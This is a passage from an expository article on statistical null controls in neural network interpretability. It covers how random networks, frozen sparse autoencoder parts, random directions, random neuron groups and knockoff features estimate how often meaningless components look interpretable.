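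Later studies match the randomisation more closely to the shortcut that could inflate a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still scored higher on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, a difference that position can't explain.

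### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues consider the random-network test a very low bar. They distinguish four ways an explanation of a network can go wrong.

Estimation error comes from limited data. A probe trained on a few hundred sentences would give somewhat different results if trained on a few hundred others. Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, as when a researcher uses a linear probe to look for information that the network stores non-linearly. A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when a researcher measures one thing and reports another, such as finding that a probe beats guessing and announcing that BERT has learned sentiment. Testing probes on random networks exposes this mistake better than it exposes the other two.

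Méloux and colleagues consider the fourth problem, non-identifiability, the most important: several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. In their example, a tiny network has an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output still equals X, which suggests that A alone produces the output, but switching off A suggests the same about B. More data of the same kind would never settle which explanation is right.

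The researcher can settle it with a different experiment, setting one unit at a time to 1 while X is 0. Setting A to 1 makes the output 1, which couldn't happen if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 also makes the output 1, which couldn't happen if only A mattered, so both units must matter. Random networks would not have helped, because before this experiment all three explanations fitted the trained network perfectly and would have had the same score in any comparison.

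## Sparse autoencoders with random parts: how often nonsense looks interpretable

A researcher using a probe starts with a concept and looks for it in the activations, whereas one using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with the trained latents and looks for a description of each. The SAE researcher can accept any description that fits, and so has as much freedom as an observer who accepts a wedge of light on any date. We therefore need to know how often a latent with no special meaning would also get a convincing description.

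### How a latent gets a description and a score

Nobody can label tens of thousands of latents by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They collect up to 15 passages that activate a latent most strongly, and GPT-4o-mini writes a short description of what the passages share, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model gets the description and 100 passages, and predicts which ones activate the latent. Half activate it, at varying strengths, and the rest are random passages that don't. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

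A high score is rarely luck, since someone tossing a coin would get 70 or more of the 100 passages right only about once in 25,000 attempts. If a latent scores 0.7, its activations follow a pattern that the description partly captures.

But the even split makes the test easy. Suppose a latent is active in one passage in a hundred, and the judge is right 90% of the time on both active and inactive passages. The description scores 0.9, yet in ordinary text 11 of every 12 passages the judge marked active would be inactive. The random passages also make vague descriptions look good. A latent that responds only to bread recipes could get the label "food" and still score well, because few of the 50 random passages would mention food.

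### Three dictionaries with frozen parts

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each latent is,

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where x is the network's activation vector and σ sets most latents to zero. The decoder is the dictionary of directions from which the SAE rebuilds x. Ordinary training adjusts both halves.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers. In their main comparison, about 160 latents are active at a time. They also trained three restricted versions on the same data. In the frozen decoder version, the decoder keeps its random starting directions and only the encoder learns. In the soft-frozen decoder version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the frozen encoder version, each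 latent's activation is a fixed random projection of x, and only the decoder learns.

The restricted versions did about as well as the fully trained SAE on three standard measures. Their interpretability score was 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Sparse probing, in which a simple classifier detects a concept from the single most relevant latent, gave 0.69 against 0.72. Causal editing gave 0.73 against 0.72. In one such edit, the researcher copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model will place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

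Those headline figures use the best restricted version for each measure, and it is not always the same one. The detailed results for one SAE design, on layer 12 of Gemma, are more mixed:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
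| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that the SAE reproduces. The frozen encoder leaves more than three times as much variance unexplained as full training does. On sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5, the frozen encoder achieves 62% of the fully trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, even with only three runs of each SAE. The word "match" in Korznikov and colleagues' abstract is too strong for most of these comparisons.

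Some of the closest ties are also uninformative. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5 on causal editing, because it never changes the intended fact but leaves all the others alone. On Llama, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. On layer 19 of Gemma, the scores were about 0.51 for full training and 0.49 for the frozen encoder. Editing barely worked for any of these SAEs, so their similar scores are poor evidence that training adds nothing.

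### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations by adding up features they had chosen themselves, so they could check which ones an SAE found. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. In the result the paper highlights, the SAE recovered 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well without finding most of the features that make it up.

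The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, did much better. Results on a second artificial benchmark, with more structured relations between features, also depended heavily on the design. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest learned direction ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. For TopK alone, it rose from 0.64 to 0.83 when the number of active latents went from 20 to 100. The 9% recovery rate therefore applies to particular designs and settings. It may not carry over to language models, whose features are unlikely to switch on and off independently as they did in the first test.

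On Gemma, restricted versions of TopK matched full training about as closely as restricted versions of the other designs did. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was specific to the artificial data. Another possibility is that TopK does find better features in Gemma, but the standard measures aren't sensitive enough to show it.

### Which version is a random placement?

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest competitor but a poor null. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37°, which is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A decoder direction that starts at right angles to some feature can move to

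0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (feature direction),

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. That is about 30 times the typical random value.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting directions lying within 37° of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder cannot align with meaningful features beyond chance, but the calculation only rules out an exact match. Every direction could still learn a substantial part of a feature.

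A stricter limit, a minimum cosine of 0.95, supports them better. Under this limit, a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with it. Yet the sparse probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so these scores evidently don't require directions that match features closely.

Another argument for the soft-frozen version is that ordinary SAEs may not move far from their starting points either. In one training run, explained variance had reached 0.82 after 10% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions were still near where they started. If they stay there through the rest of training, the soft-frozen SAE is close to an ordinary SAE, and we should expect the two to score alike. We then can't use their similarity to judge how a meaningless dictionary would score.

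Freezing the decoder has a more basic problem as a null for the interpretability score. That score depends only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is still trained. The frozen decoder restricts the encoder indirectly, since the encoder has to learn activations that suit the available directions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE among its latents. The interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and the sparse probing score hardly changed, while the causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

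The frozen encoder comes closest to a random placement, because each of its latents responds to a random direction that training never changed. Even so, about 30% of these latents score above 0.7.

Random directions can look interpretable because words with related meanings tend to have similar activation vectors. A direction that gives one of them a high value will often give the others high values too. About 160 of 73,728 latents are active at a time, so the average latent responds to only one token (a word or piece of a word) in 460. With so few tokens, a single group of similar words can easily dominate.

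Korznikov and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. This explains the sparse probing results, where the searcher picks the best latent for each concept. It doesn't explain the 30% pass rate on the interpretability test, because they drew those 200 latents at random, and a larger dictionary doesn't by itself raise the proportion that pass.

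Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, setting the activation threshold so that about as many latents were active as in the trained SAE. The random SAE scored 0.694 on interpretability, compared with 0.790 for the trained one. These scores come from a different scoring set-up and may not be comparable with the 0.7 threshold above. For instance, if 70% of the test examples were inactive, a judge who always answered "inactive" would score 0.70.

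### How many passing latents could be accidents?

The frozen encoder gives an estimated chance match rate of p = 0.30 at a threshold of 0.7. To turn this into a false share, we also need R, the fraction of fully trained latents that score above 0.7. Their mean score of 0.90 sets a minimum. Latents above the threshold can score at most 1, and the rest at most 0.7, so

0.90 ≤ R + 0.7(1 − R),

which gives R ≥ 2/3. The true value is probably well above this, because R equals 2/3 only if every latent scores exactly 1 or exactly 0.7.

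Dividing p by R, as in earlier sections, gives a false share between 30% and 45%. That calculation assumes every trained latent could pass by accident, which made little difference when genuine matches were rare. Here the assumption contradicts the data, because if every trained latent were meaningless and passed at the random rate, only 30% would pass, but at least two-thirds do.

A better estimate lets a fraction m of the trained latents be meaningless. They pass 30% of the time, and the others pass at most every time. So R ≤ 0.30m + (1 − m), which means m can be at most (1 − R)/0.70. The false share is 0.30m/R, so

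false share ≤ 0.30(1 − R) / (0.70R).

| Trained latents above 0.7 (R) | False share if all are potential accidents | Upper limit if only some are |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 67% | 45% | 21% |
| 80% | 38% | 11% |
| 90% | 33% | 5% |

Sampling error widens these limits somewhat. If the 30% comes from 200 latents, the true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 37%. A true rate of 37% would raise the 21% in the first row to 29%.

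The assumption that meaningless trained latents pass only as often as random ones matters far more. Training favours directions that pick out compact groups of inputs, because these allow a good reconstruction with few active latents. But the network may never treat such a group as a unit. The latent would then be meaningless as a description of the network, but it could still pass much more often than a random projection.

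The soft-frozen decoder shows how much this could matter. Its mean interpretability score in the detailed results is 0.88, so by the same reasoning at least 60% of its latents score above 0.7. If meaningless trained latents passed as often as the trained SAE's latents overall, p would equal R, and the upper limit on the false share would be 100%. The estimate of at most 21% therefore depends on the frozen encoder being the right null.

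"False" here also refers only to the inference that a latent's direction is one of the network's own concepts. The label itself can be accurate. A random latent labeled "names of sports teams" with a score of 0.9 really does tend to respond to names of sports teams.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A researcher can instead leave the SAE intact and randomise the network, as in the previous section's comparisons with random copies. This tests whether the network learned anything that the SAE could find, rather than whether the SAE found a special direction.

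Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 64 latents for every number in the activation vector and 32 latents active at a time. They compared the trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained word vectors.

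They also included a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the vector for "cat" in one sentence was unrelated to the vector for "cat" in the next.

For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then read examples with certain tokens marked and judged whether those tokens had activated the latent. Its judgments were scored by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

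The control suggests that the random networks' high scores come from their consistent word vectors, because even trained weights gave scores near chance without such vectors. As with the random BERT, the random layers preserve word identity, and a latent that responds to a particular word is easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If a share q_t of its activation falls on token t, the entropy is

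H = −Σ q_t log₂ q_t.

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, where latents responded to more varied tokens. Entropy tended to be lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way. Some latents in the trained network responded to many different tokens and still got high scores. In the random networks, latents that responded to more varied tokens generally scored worse.

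Individual latents show the difference too. One from layer 20 of a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. Another, from layer 4, responded to "Christian" in "Hans Christian Andersen" and "Christian leaders", and its description mentioned religion and technology. Both latents follow a simple rule that their descriptions left out. Someone who read only the descriptions would think the random network held abstract concepts.

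A short calculation shows how random layers can preserve this structure. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz + noise, where z lists a few active features and D holds their directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The same few features are still active, but in new directions. In small experiments, random layers with a non-linear step made even unstructured noise look sparser when analysed with an SAE. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparseness of language or add some of their own.

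### What a tied score can show

Defenders of SAEs replied that this was no surprise. One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that the published examples from random networks all responded to single tokens, the easiest kind of latent for a language model to describe. The thread also quotes a control that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2023. Its researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token latents, such as ones for "span" and "nature", but could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

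Heap and colleagues accept much of this. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. Their entropy results support the defenders on the main point, because the latents from trained and random networks differ even where their scores are similar.

Some of the scores fail to separate dictionaries known to differ. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. Their average cosine similarity with the matching true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, yet almost all of them scored above 0.99 on one sparse-probing task. A benchmark for removing spurious correlations ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The interpretability score can't be checked this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe. But Heap and colleagues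 trained one SAE with very few latents. It reconstructed its input much worse than the standard SAE but had about the same interpretability score.

Random variation can also hide a small difference. When Chanin scored the same trained SAE three times with 200 latents, the results had a standard deviation of 0.010. With that much noise, two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.03 for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. The scores in the headline comparison, 0.87 and 0.90, differ by 0.03, so the data are compatible with no real advantage or with an advantage of several hundredths.

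Less noisy tests do separate trained SAEs from random ones. With 113 probing datasets instead of the usual handful, and five latents per probe, Chanin's trained SAE scored 0.881 and the fully random one 0.745. Scores for each varied by 0.003 or less across repeated runs. Given this gap, the trained SAE's latents can't be equivalent to random projections. But 0.745 is high enough that someone who saw only that score might think the random SAE was weak but meaningful.

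But if a dictionary of random projections can get a respectable score, researchers can't cite such a score as evidence that an SAE has found the network's own concepts. They can't cite a persuasive label either, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Chanin also cites an earlier finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of latents recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start. A latent that appears in only one run may still describe a real pattern in the text, but it is hard to see it as a basic unit of the network.

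Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new SAE design, repeating the runs, and reporting the gap separately for each measure. For the interpretability score, the gap over the frozen encoder is the most informative. It would be more useful if researchers also reported the share of latents that pass at several thresholds, since an average of 0.90 could mean that anywhere from a few latents to a third of the dictionary fail.

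## Random directions and random groups of neurons as null placements

Using a random network or a frozen encoder changes part of what the researcher wants to study. The researcher can instead keep the trained network intact and examine random directions in activation space or random groups of neurons. These null placements are the closest equivalent to drawing imaginary spirals at random points on the panels at Picture Rocks.

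### Rotating the axes

An early test of this kind comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They studied image classifiers such as AlexNet, in which each unit produces a coarse map of where in the picture it is active. They compared these maps with images labelled for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit they kept only the strongest 0.5% of its activations and measured

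IoU = area in both the active region and the concept / area in either.

A unit counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

Sampling luck is unlikely to push a unit past the IoU threshold of 0.04, except for very rare concepts. Suppose a unit's active area and a concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels. The unit passes if only about 8% of its active area falls on the concept, but a unit unrelated to the concept would put about 0.5% of its active area there, for an IoU of 0.0025.

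Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units were as interpretable as individual units. To test this, Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 units from an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and multiplied its activations by a random rotation matrix, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mixture of all 256. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

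A rotation can be undone, so it destroys no information. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed this by retraining the upper layers of an AlexNet on top of a rotated layer. The retrained network reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% with the layer unrotated. The test therefore randomizes only the axes and keeps the images, the labels, the match criterion and the information in the layer the same.

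### The matches that survive

After the rotation, a fifth as many concepts had a detector. These matches reflect a real association, because if a layer encodes heads, for example, almost any mixture of its units will carry some of that information. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated head detector whose top images look highly consistent, although it has a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single unit. Someone who looked only at the top images could easily miss the difference.

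A match on a rotated axis is accidental only in the sense that the axis was chosen at random. The rotation test therefore estimates how many concepts would have a detector if the network's own axes were no better than any others.

The remaining 20% counts concepts rather than units, so it is not a false share. Estimating p requires the number of matching units, which can fall by more or less than the number of concepts. Suppose 100 of the original units match 50 different concepts. If 10 rotated units match 10 concepts, the number of concepts falls by 80% but the match rate per unit falls by 90%. If 40 rotated units match the same 10 easy concepts, the match rate falls by only 60%.

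The result also depends on the network's design. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the test on ResNet-50, a later image classifier, and again finds a drop in the number of interpretable units. The number does not drop in a version without the final ReLU, which sets each unit's negative values to zero, and it rises in ConvNeXt, which also has no ReLU at that point. Both of these networks also match far fewer concepts to begin with. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes training more likely to line concepts up with units. Without it, a labelled unit may be no more special than a labelled random direction.

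Language models show a similar pattern. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that could account for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about a hundredth as many components when they used neurons just after the nonlinear step as when they used the outputs of the next matrix, which mixes those neurons together. About 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the behaviour.

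Neurons can be more interpretable than random directions without being the best directions to study. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024) reports that randomly chosen SAE latents were significantly more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons.

### Estimating the null from the bulk

The rotation test starts with a list of concepts. Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, start with random directions instead and ask which ones affect the network's decisions. For each direction v, they calculate how quickly the probability of a class changes as an input's activation vector z moves along v:

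S = ∇p(z) · v.

A direction's score is the standard deviation of S across all inputs. The score measures the direction's influence on a class, so a person still has to look at examples to decide what concept, if any, the direction represents.

A researcher can pick out the influential directions by comparing each candidate with a fresh set of random directions to get a p-value, then applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the J p-values from smallest to largest and compares the jth with jα/J, where α is the tolerated false discovery rate. Every direction up to and including the last one whose p-value falls below its limit counts as a discovery. But with 500 candidates and 1,000 fresh comparisons for each, this method takes half a million random directions.

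Janik and Sankaran avoid that cost by using the local false discovery rate. They assume that most of the directions are null, fit a curve to the bulk of the scores, and treat that curve as the null distribution. At any given score,

local false discovery rate ≈ null directions expected near that score / directions observed near it.

The invented example below has 1,000 random directions, with a bell curve fitted to the bulk of their scores. Scores are in standard deviations above the curve's centre.

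| Score | Expected from the null curve | Observed | Local false discovery rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 16.5 | 18 | 92% |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 4.9 | 8 | 61% |
| 3.0 to 3.5 | 1.1 | 6 | 19% |
| Above 3.5 | 0.2 | 6 | 4% |

A researcher who accepts a local rate of up to 20% would keep the 12 directions that score above 3.0. The null curve predicts 1.35 directions above that score, so about 11% of the selection should be accidental. This share is below 20% because the selection includes the directions above 3.5, which are much less likely to be accidental. To keep the expected false share below 5%, the researcher could keep only the top six.

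Janik and Sankaran tried the method on a small network with 20 hidden units that sorts points in a square into three classes: an upper region, a lower region and a disc in the middle. They drew 500 random directions. For the upper and lower classes, the selected directions mostly pointed across the boundary between them. For the disc, they pointed many ways, as expected for a round boundary. These results are encouraging, but the experiment could not check the false discovery rate because nobody knew which of the 500 directions were truly null.

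### When no direction is null

Fitting the null to the bulk of the results resembles estimating the background from the Prestons' histogram. In both cases, the searcher assumes that most ordinary-looking results are accidents, which is hard to defend for random directions.

Suppose a class depends on only one direction, w, in a space of 20 dimensions. A random direction is almost never exactly at right angles to w, so none of the 500 directions is strictly null. The typical one has about 16% of the influence that w has, and about one in 50 has at least half. The scores form one continuous spread, with no separate group that arose by chance. If the class depended twice as strongly on w, every score would double, including those in the bulk, so the local false discovery rates would not change. The ten or so directions with the most influence would also all be approximations of w, so they would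 represent one concept rather than ten.

If the class depends on many concepts whose effects are spread evenly over all 20 dimensions, every direction gets the same score and the search finds nothing, even though every direction matters. The method can only show that a direction has unusually large influence compared with other random directions, so the directions it doesn't pick out may still affect the class.

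In large networks, a random sample is also unlikely to include a direction close to a particular concept. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the best of 500 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.06 with the concept. Janik and Sankaran suggest drawing more candidates from directions in which the data lie.

Another option is to calculate the null from geometry. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for directions in the space of a model's P trained weights. If a direction carries no information, its cosine with a given gradient should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√P. This width does not depend on the observed scores, so widespread real effects can't inflate it.

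The same study also tested a single random vector on many items. Its mean cosine was 2.86 × 10⁻⁶, and the 95% interval, from 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.06 × 10⁻⁶, excluded zero. This is probably because the gradients for different items resemble one another, so a vector that points slightly towards one also points slightly towards many others. Adding test items would not fix this, but drawing more random vectors would.

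### Random groups of neurons

If a concept is spread over several neurons, the natural candidate is a group of neurons. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided the neurons of image classifiers into clusters, using either the weights that connect them or the correlations between their activations. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, so the cluster and the random groups differed only in which neurons they contained.

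They then ranked each cluster among its 20 groups. This ranking relies on the scores being exchangeable, meaning that swapping them between groups would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. If a cluster is no different from a random group of neurons, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The scores can be correlated, as they will be when all the groups come from one layer, as long as only the property under test could distinguish the cluster from the other groups. Random groups from other layers would break this condition, because neurons at different depths have different functions.

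The best possible rank gives a p-value of only 1/20, so no single cluster can provide strong evidence. Hod and colleagues therefore combined the n clusters in a network into a Fisher statistic,

−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is a cluster's rank as a fraction, adjusted to the middle of its step. Chance alone gives 0.98 on average, and an excess of top-ranked clusters pushes the statistic higher.

They used four measures, each on five types of network and four ways of clustering:

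| Measure | Significant results out of 20 |
|---|---:|
| Accuracy lost when the group is switched off | 19 |
| How strongly one image can excite the whole group | 15 |
| How unevenly switching off the group affects different classes | 2 |
| How clearly the group's preferred image belongs to one class | 4 |

Clusters were often important, and their neurons tended to respond to related features of the input, but those features rarely corresponded to a single class. Of the 80 results, 40 passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, so the cut-off was 40 × 0.05/80 = 0.025, and on average no more than about two of the 40 should be due to chance. That guarantee assumes independent tests, but many of the tests used the same networks with different measures and ways of clustering. The Fisher calculation also treats clusters within a network as independent, so its smallest p-value, 8 × 10⁻¹²¹, should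 not be taken literally.

A few unusually important clusters can make the overall result significant even when the typical cluster matters less than a random group. In one set of networks trained on small photographs, the Fisher statistic for lost accuracy was 1.50, well above chance, but the clusters averaged 0.68 on a scale where 1 means equal to the random groups.

Random groups can also have large effects. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a model's input. They used 12 methods to select sets of 100 heads that attend to the relevant part of an image, then forced those heads to attend to either the right or the wrong picture and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Random sets matched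 by layer scored between −0.34 and 0.84, and no selected set was significantly better than its random counterparts. Earlier studies had used a single random set as their baseline, so the same heads could have seemed impressive or useless depending on which set was drawn.

In a different test, Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads' access to the image entirely. Blocking two of the selected sets did more damage than blocking any of their 250 random counterparts. The p-value for each is 1/251, or 0.004, and rises to 0.048 after correction for the 12 methods. Random heads can steer an answer without being necessary for it, so each intervention needs its own null distribution.

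Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in models that process sound (*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*). One model described silent recordings as "happy" 20% of the time. Shifting the activations of neurons linked to happiness raised this to 100%, but doing the same to the best of five random sets of neurons raised it to 45%. A researcher who compared the result only with the unmodified model would credit the chosen neurons with an effect that random ones can partly produce.

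With five random sets, the smallest possible rank-based p-value for one concept is 1/6. Lin and colleagues therefore used a t-test, which assumes that scores from random sets follow a bell curve. After correction, 42 of 72 results were significant. They also combined the ranks over all the concepts in each model, which avoids that assumption. If the chosen set were another random set, its rank among the six would average 3.5. The average was 1.21 and 1.17 in two of the models and 2.50 in the third.

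Matching may matter for single latents too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests claims about SAE latents against several kinds of control. Random directions passed 2% of the time. In another run, 7% of controls passed when matched to the real latents on how often they were active. The two runs defined the concept differently, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the concern that random directions may be too weak a control.

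### Grandmother cells in a tabular model

A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that responds to only one concept, such as one's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it hospital emergency records and four prediction tasks, and used broad diagnostic categories as the concepts. They searched 2,304 neurons, 192 in each of 12 layers.

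For each concept, they ranked the neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the diagnosis. A neuron ranked r out of N has a surprisal of −ln(r/N), so higher-ranked neurons have higher surprisal. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. A perfect grandmother cell would have a selectivity of 1 for its concept.

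The null hypothesis is that neurons and concepts are exchangeable, with no neuron preferring any concept. Knauer and Rodner draw no random directions or groups. They hold the network, the records and all the measured associations fixed, and use the other neurons as null placements. To get a formula, they also assume that the scores are independent, which is stronger than exchangeability. Each pair of neuron and concept then has two p-values:

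p(surprisal) = r/N

p(selectivity) = (1 − selectivity)^(C − 1)

They take the smaller one and multiply it by 2NC, a Bonferroni correction for two tests on every pair.

The best pair was significant in two of the four tasks. For predicting transfer to intensive care, one neuron had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations, with a corrected p-value of about two in a million. For predicting hospitalisation, another had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents (p = 0.006). The best pairs for the other two tasks had p-values of 0.89 and 1. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found moderately selective neurons but no grandmother cells.

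The surprisal half of the test can never give a significant result. The smallest possible value of r/N is 1/N, and multiplying it by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. This is reasonable, because some neuron has to rank first for every concept. But it means that significance depends on selectivity alone, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge.

High selectivity can come from a strong link with one concept or from weak links with all the others. The intensive-care neuron ranks only fifth for congenital malformations, with a surprisal of 6.13, but its selectivity implies that its surprisals for all the other concepts add up to just 2.3. Assuming 20 concepts, which roughly reproduces the reported p-value, the surprisals for the other 19 should add up to about 19 under the null. The result is therefore extreme mainly because the neuron carries so little information about the other diagnoses.

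That could easily happen without any special selectivity for malformations. If some neurons vary little or mostly carry noise, they will rank low for nearly every concept, and one moderate association will make them look highly selective. The formula counts 19 low ranks as 19 independent coincidences, when they may have a single cause. Related diagnoses and correlated neurons also break the independence assumption, so the p-value of two in a million is probably much too small.

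A researcher could avoid the formula by repeating the whole search on null placements. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this for SAE latents, using shuffled labels. On TabPFN, shuffling each patient's full set of diagnoses among the patients would preserve the correlations between diagnoses and between neurons, but would test only whether the neurons carry any information about the diagnoses. To test whether individual neurons are more selective than random directions, a researcher could rotate the 192 axes in each layer at random many times, repeat the search after each rotation, and count how often the best rotated axis reaches a selectivity of 0.73.

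## A sentiment search with a synthetic copy of every feature

Random directions and shuffled labels can mislead when the candidates are correlated with one another. In film reviews, a latent that responds to exclamation marks may be more active in positive reviews only because it tends to be active alongside a latent that responds to praise. It could easily predict sentiment better than a random direction, yet add no information about sentiment once the praise latent's activity is known. The knockoff method gives every feature its own null placement, a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the label beyond what those correlations produce. Enkhbayar (2025) used this method in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* to search an SAE for latents that carry sentiment.

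### A rival for each feature

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced the method for linear models. That version requires more observations than features, and a response that is a weighted sum of the features plus bell-curve noise. A "positive" or "negative" label doesn't fit that description. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) allowed the label to depend on the features in any way, but its version requires the observations to be independent draws and the researcher to know the joint distribution of the features.

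A feature is null in their sense if it gives no further information about the label once all the other features are known. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged, and the researcher must make the copies without looking at the labels.

Under the first condition, the copy of the exclamation-mark latent correlates with the praise latent as strongly as the real one does. If the exclamation-mark latent is null, a method that treats both columns alike can't distinguish the real latent from its copy, so each is equally likely to look more important.

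Shuffled copies fail this condition. Barber and Candès simulated 300 observations of 100 features, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, and let 30 of the features affect the response. Copies made by shuffling the observations kept their correlations with one another but lost their correlations with the real features. The other 70 features, which were null, then looked much better than their shuffled copies because they were correlated with the 30 that affected the response. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, an average of 45.61% of the selected features were null with shuffled copies, compared with 12.29% with knockoffs.

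### Counting losses to estimate accidental wins

The researcher fits one model to the features and their copies together and compares the weights:

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|.

W is positive when the real feature beats its synthetic copy and negative when it loses. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of W for the null features behave like independent coin flips, whatever the sizes of the W values. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates the number of null features with W at or above t.

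The knockoff+ rule uses this to set a threshold τ for a target false discovery rate q. It takes the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and selects every feature with W of at least τ.

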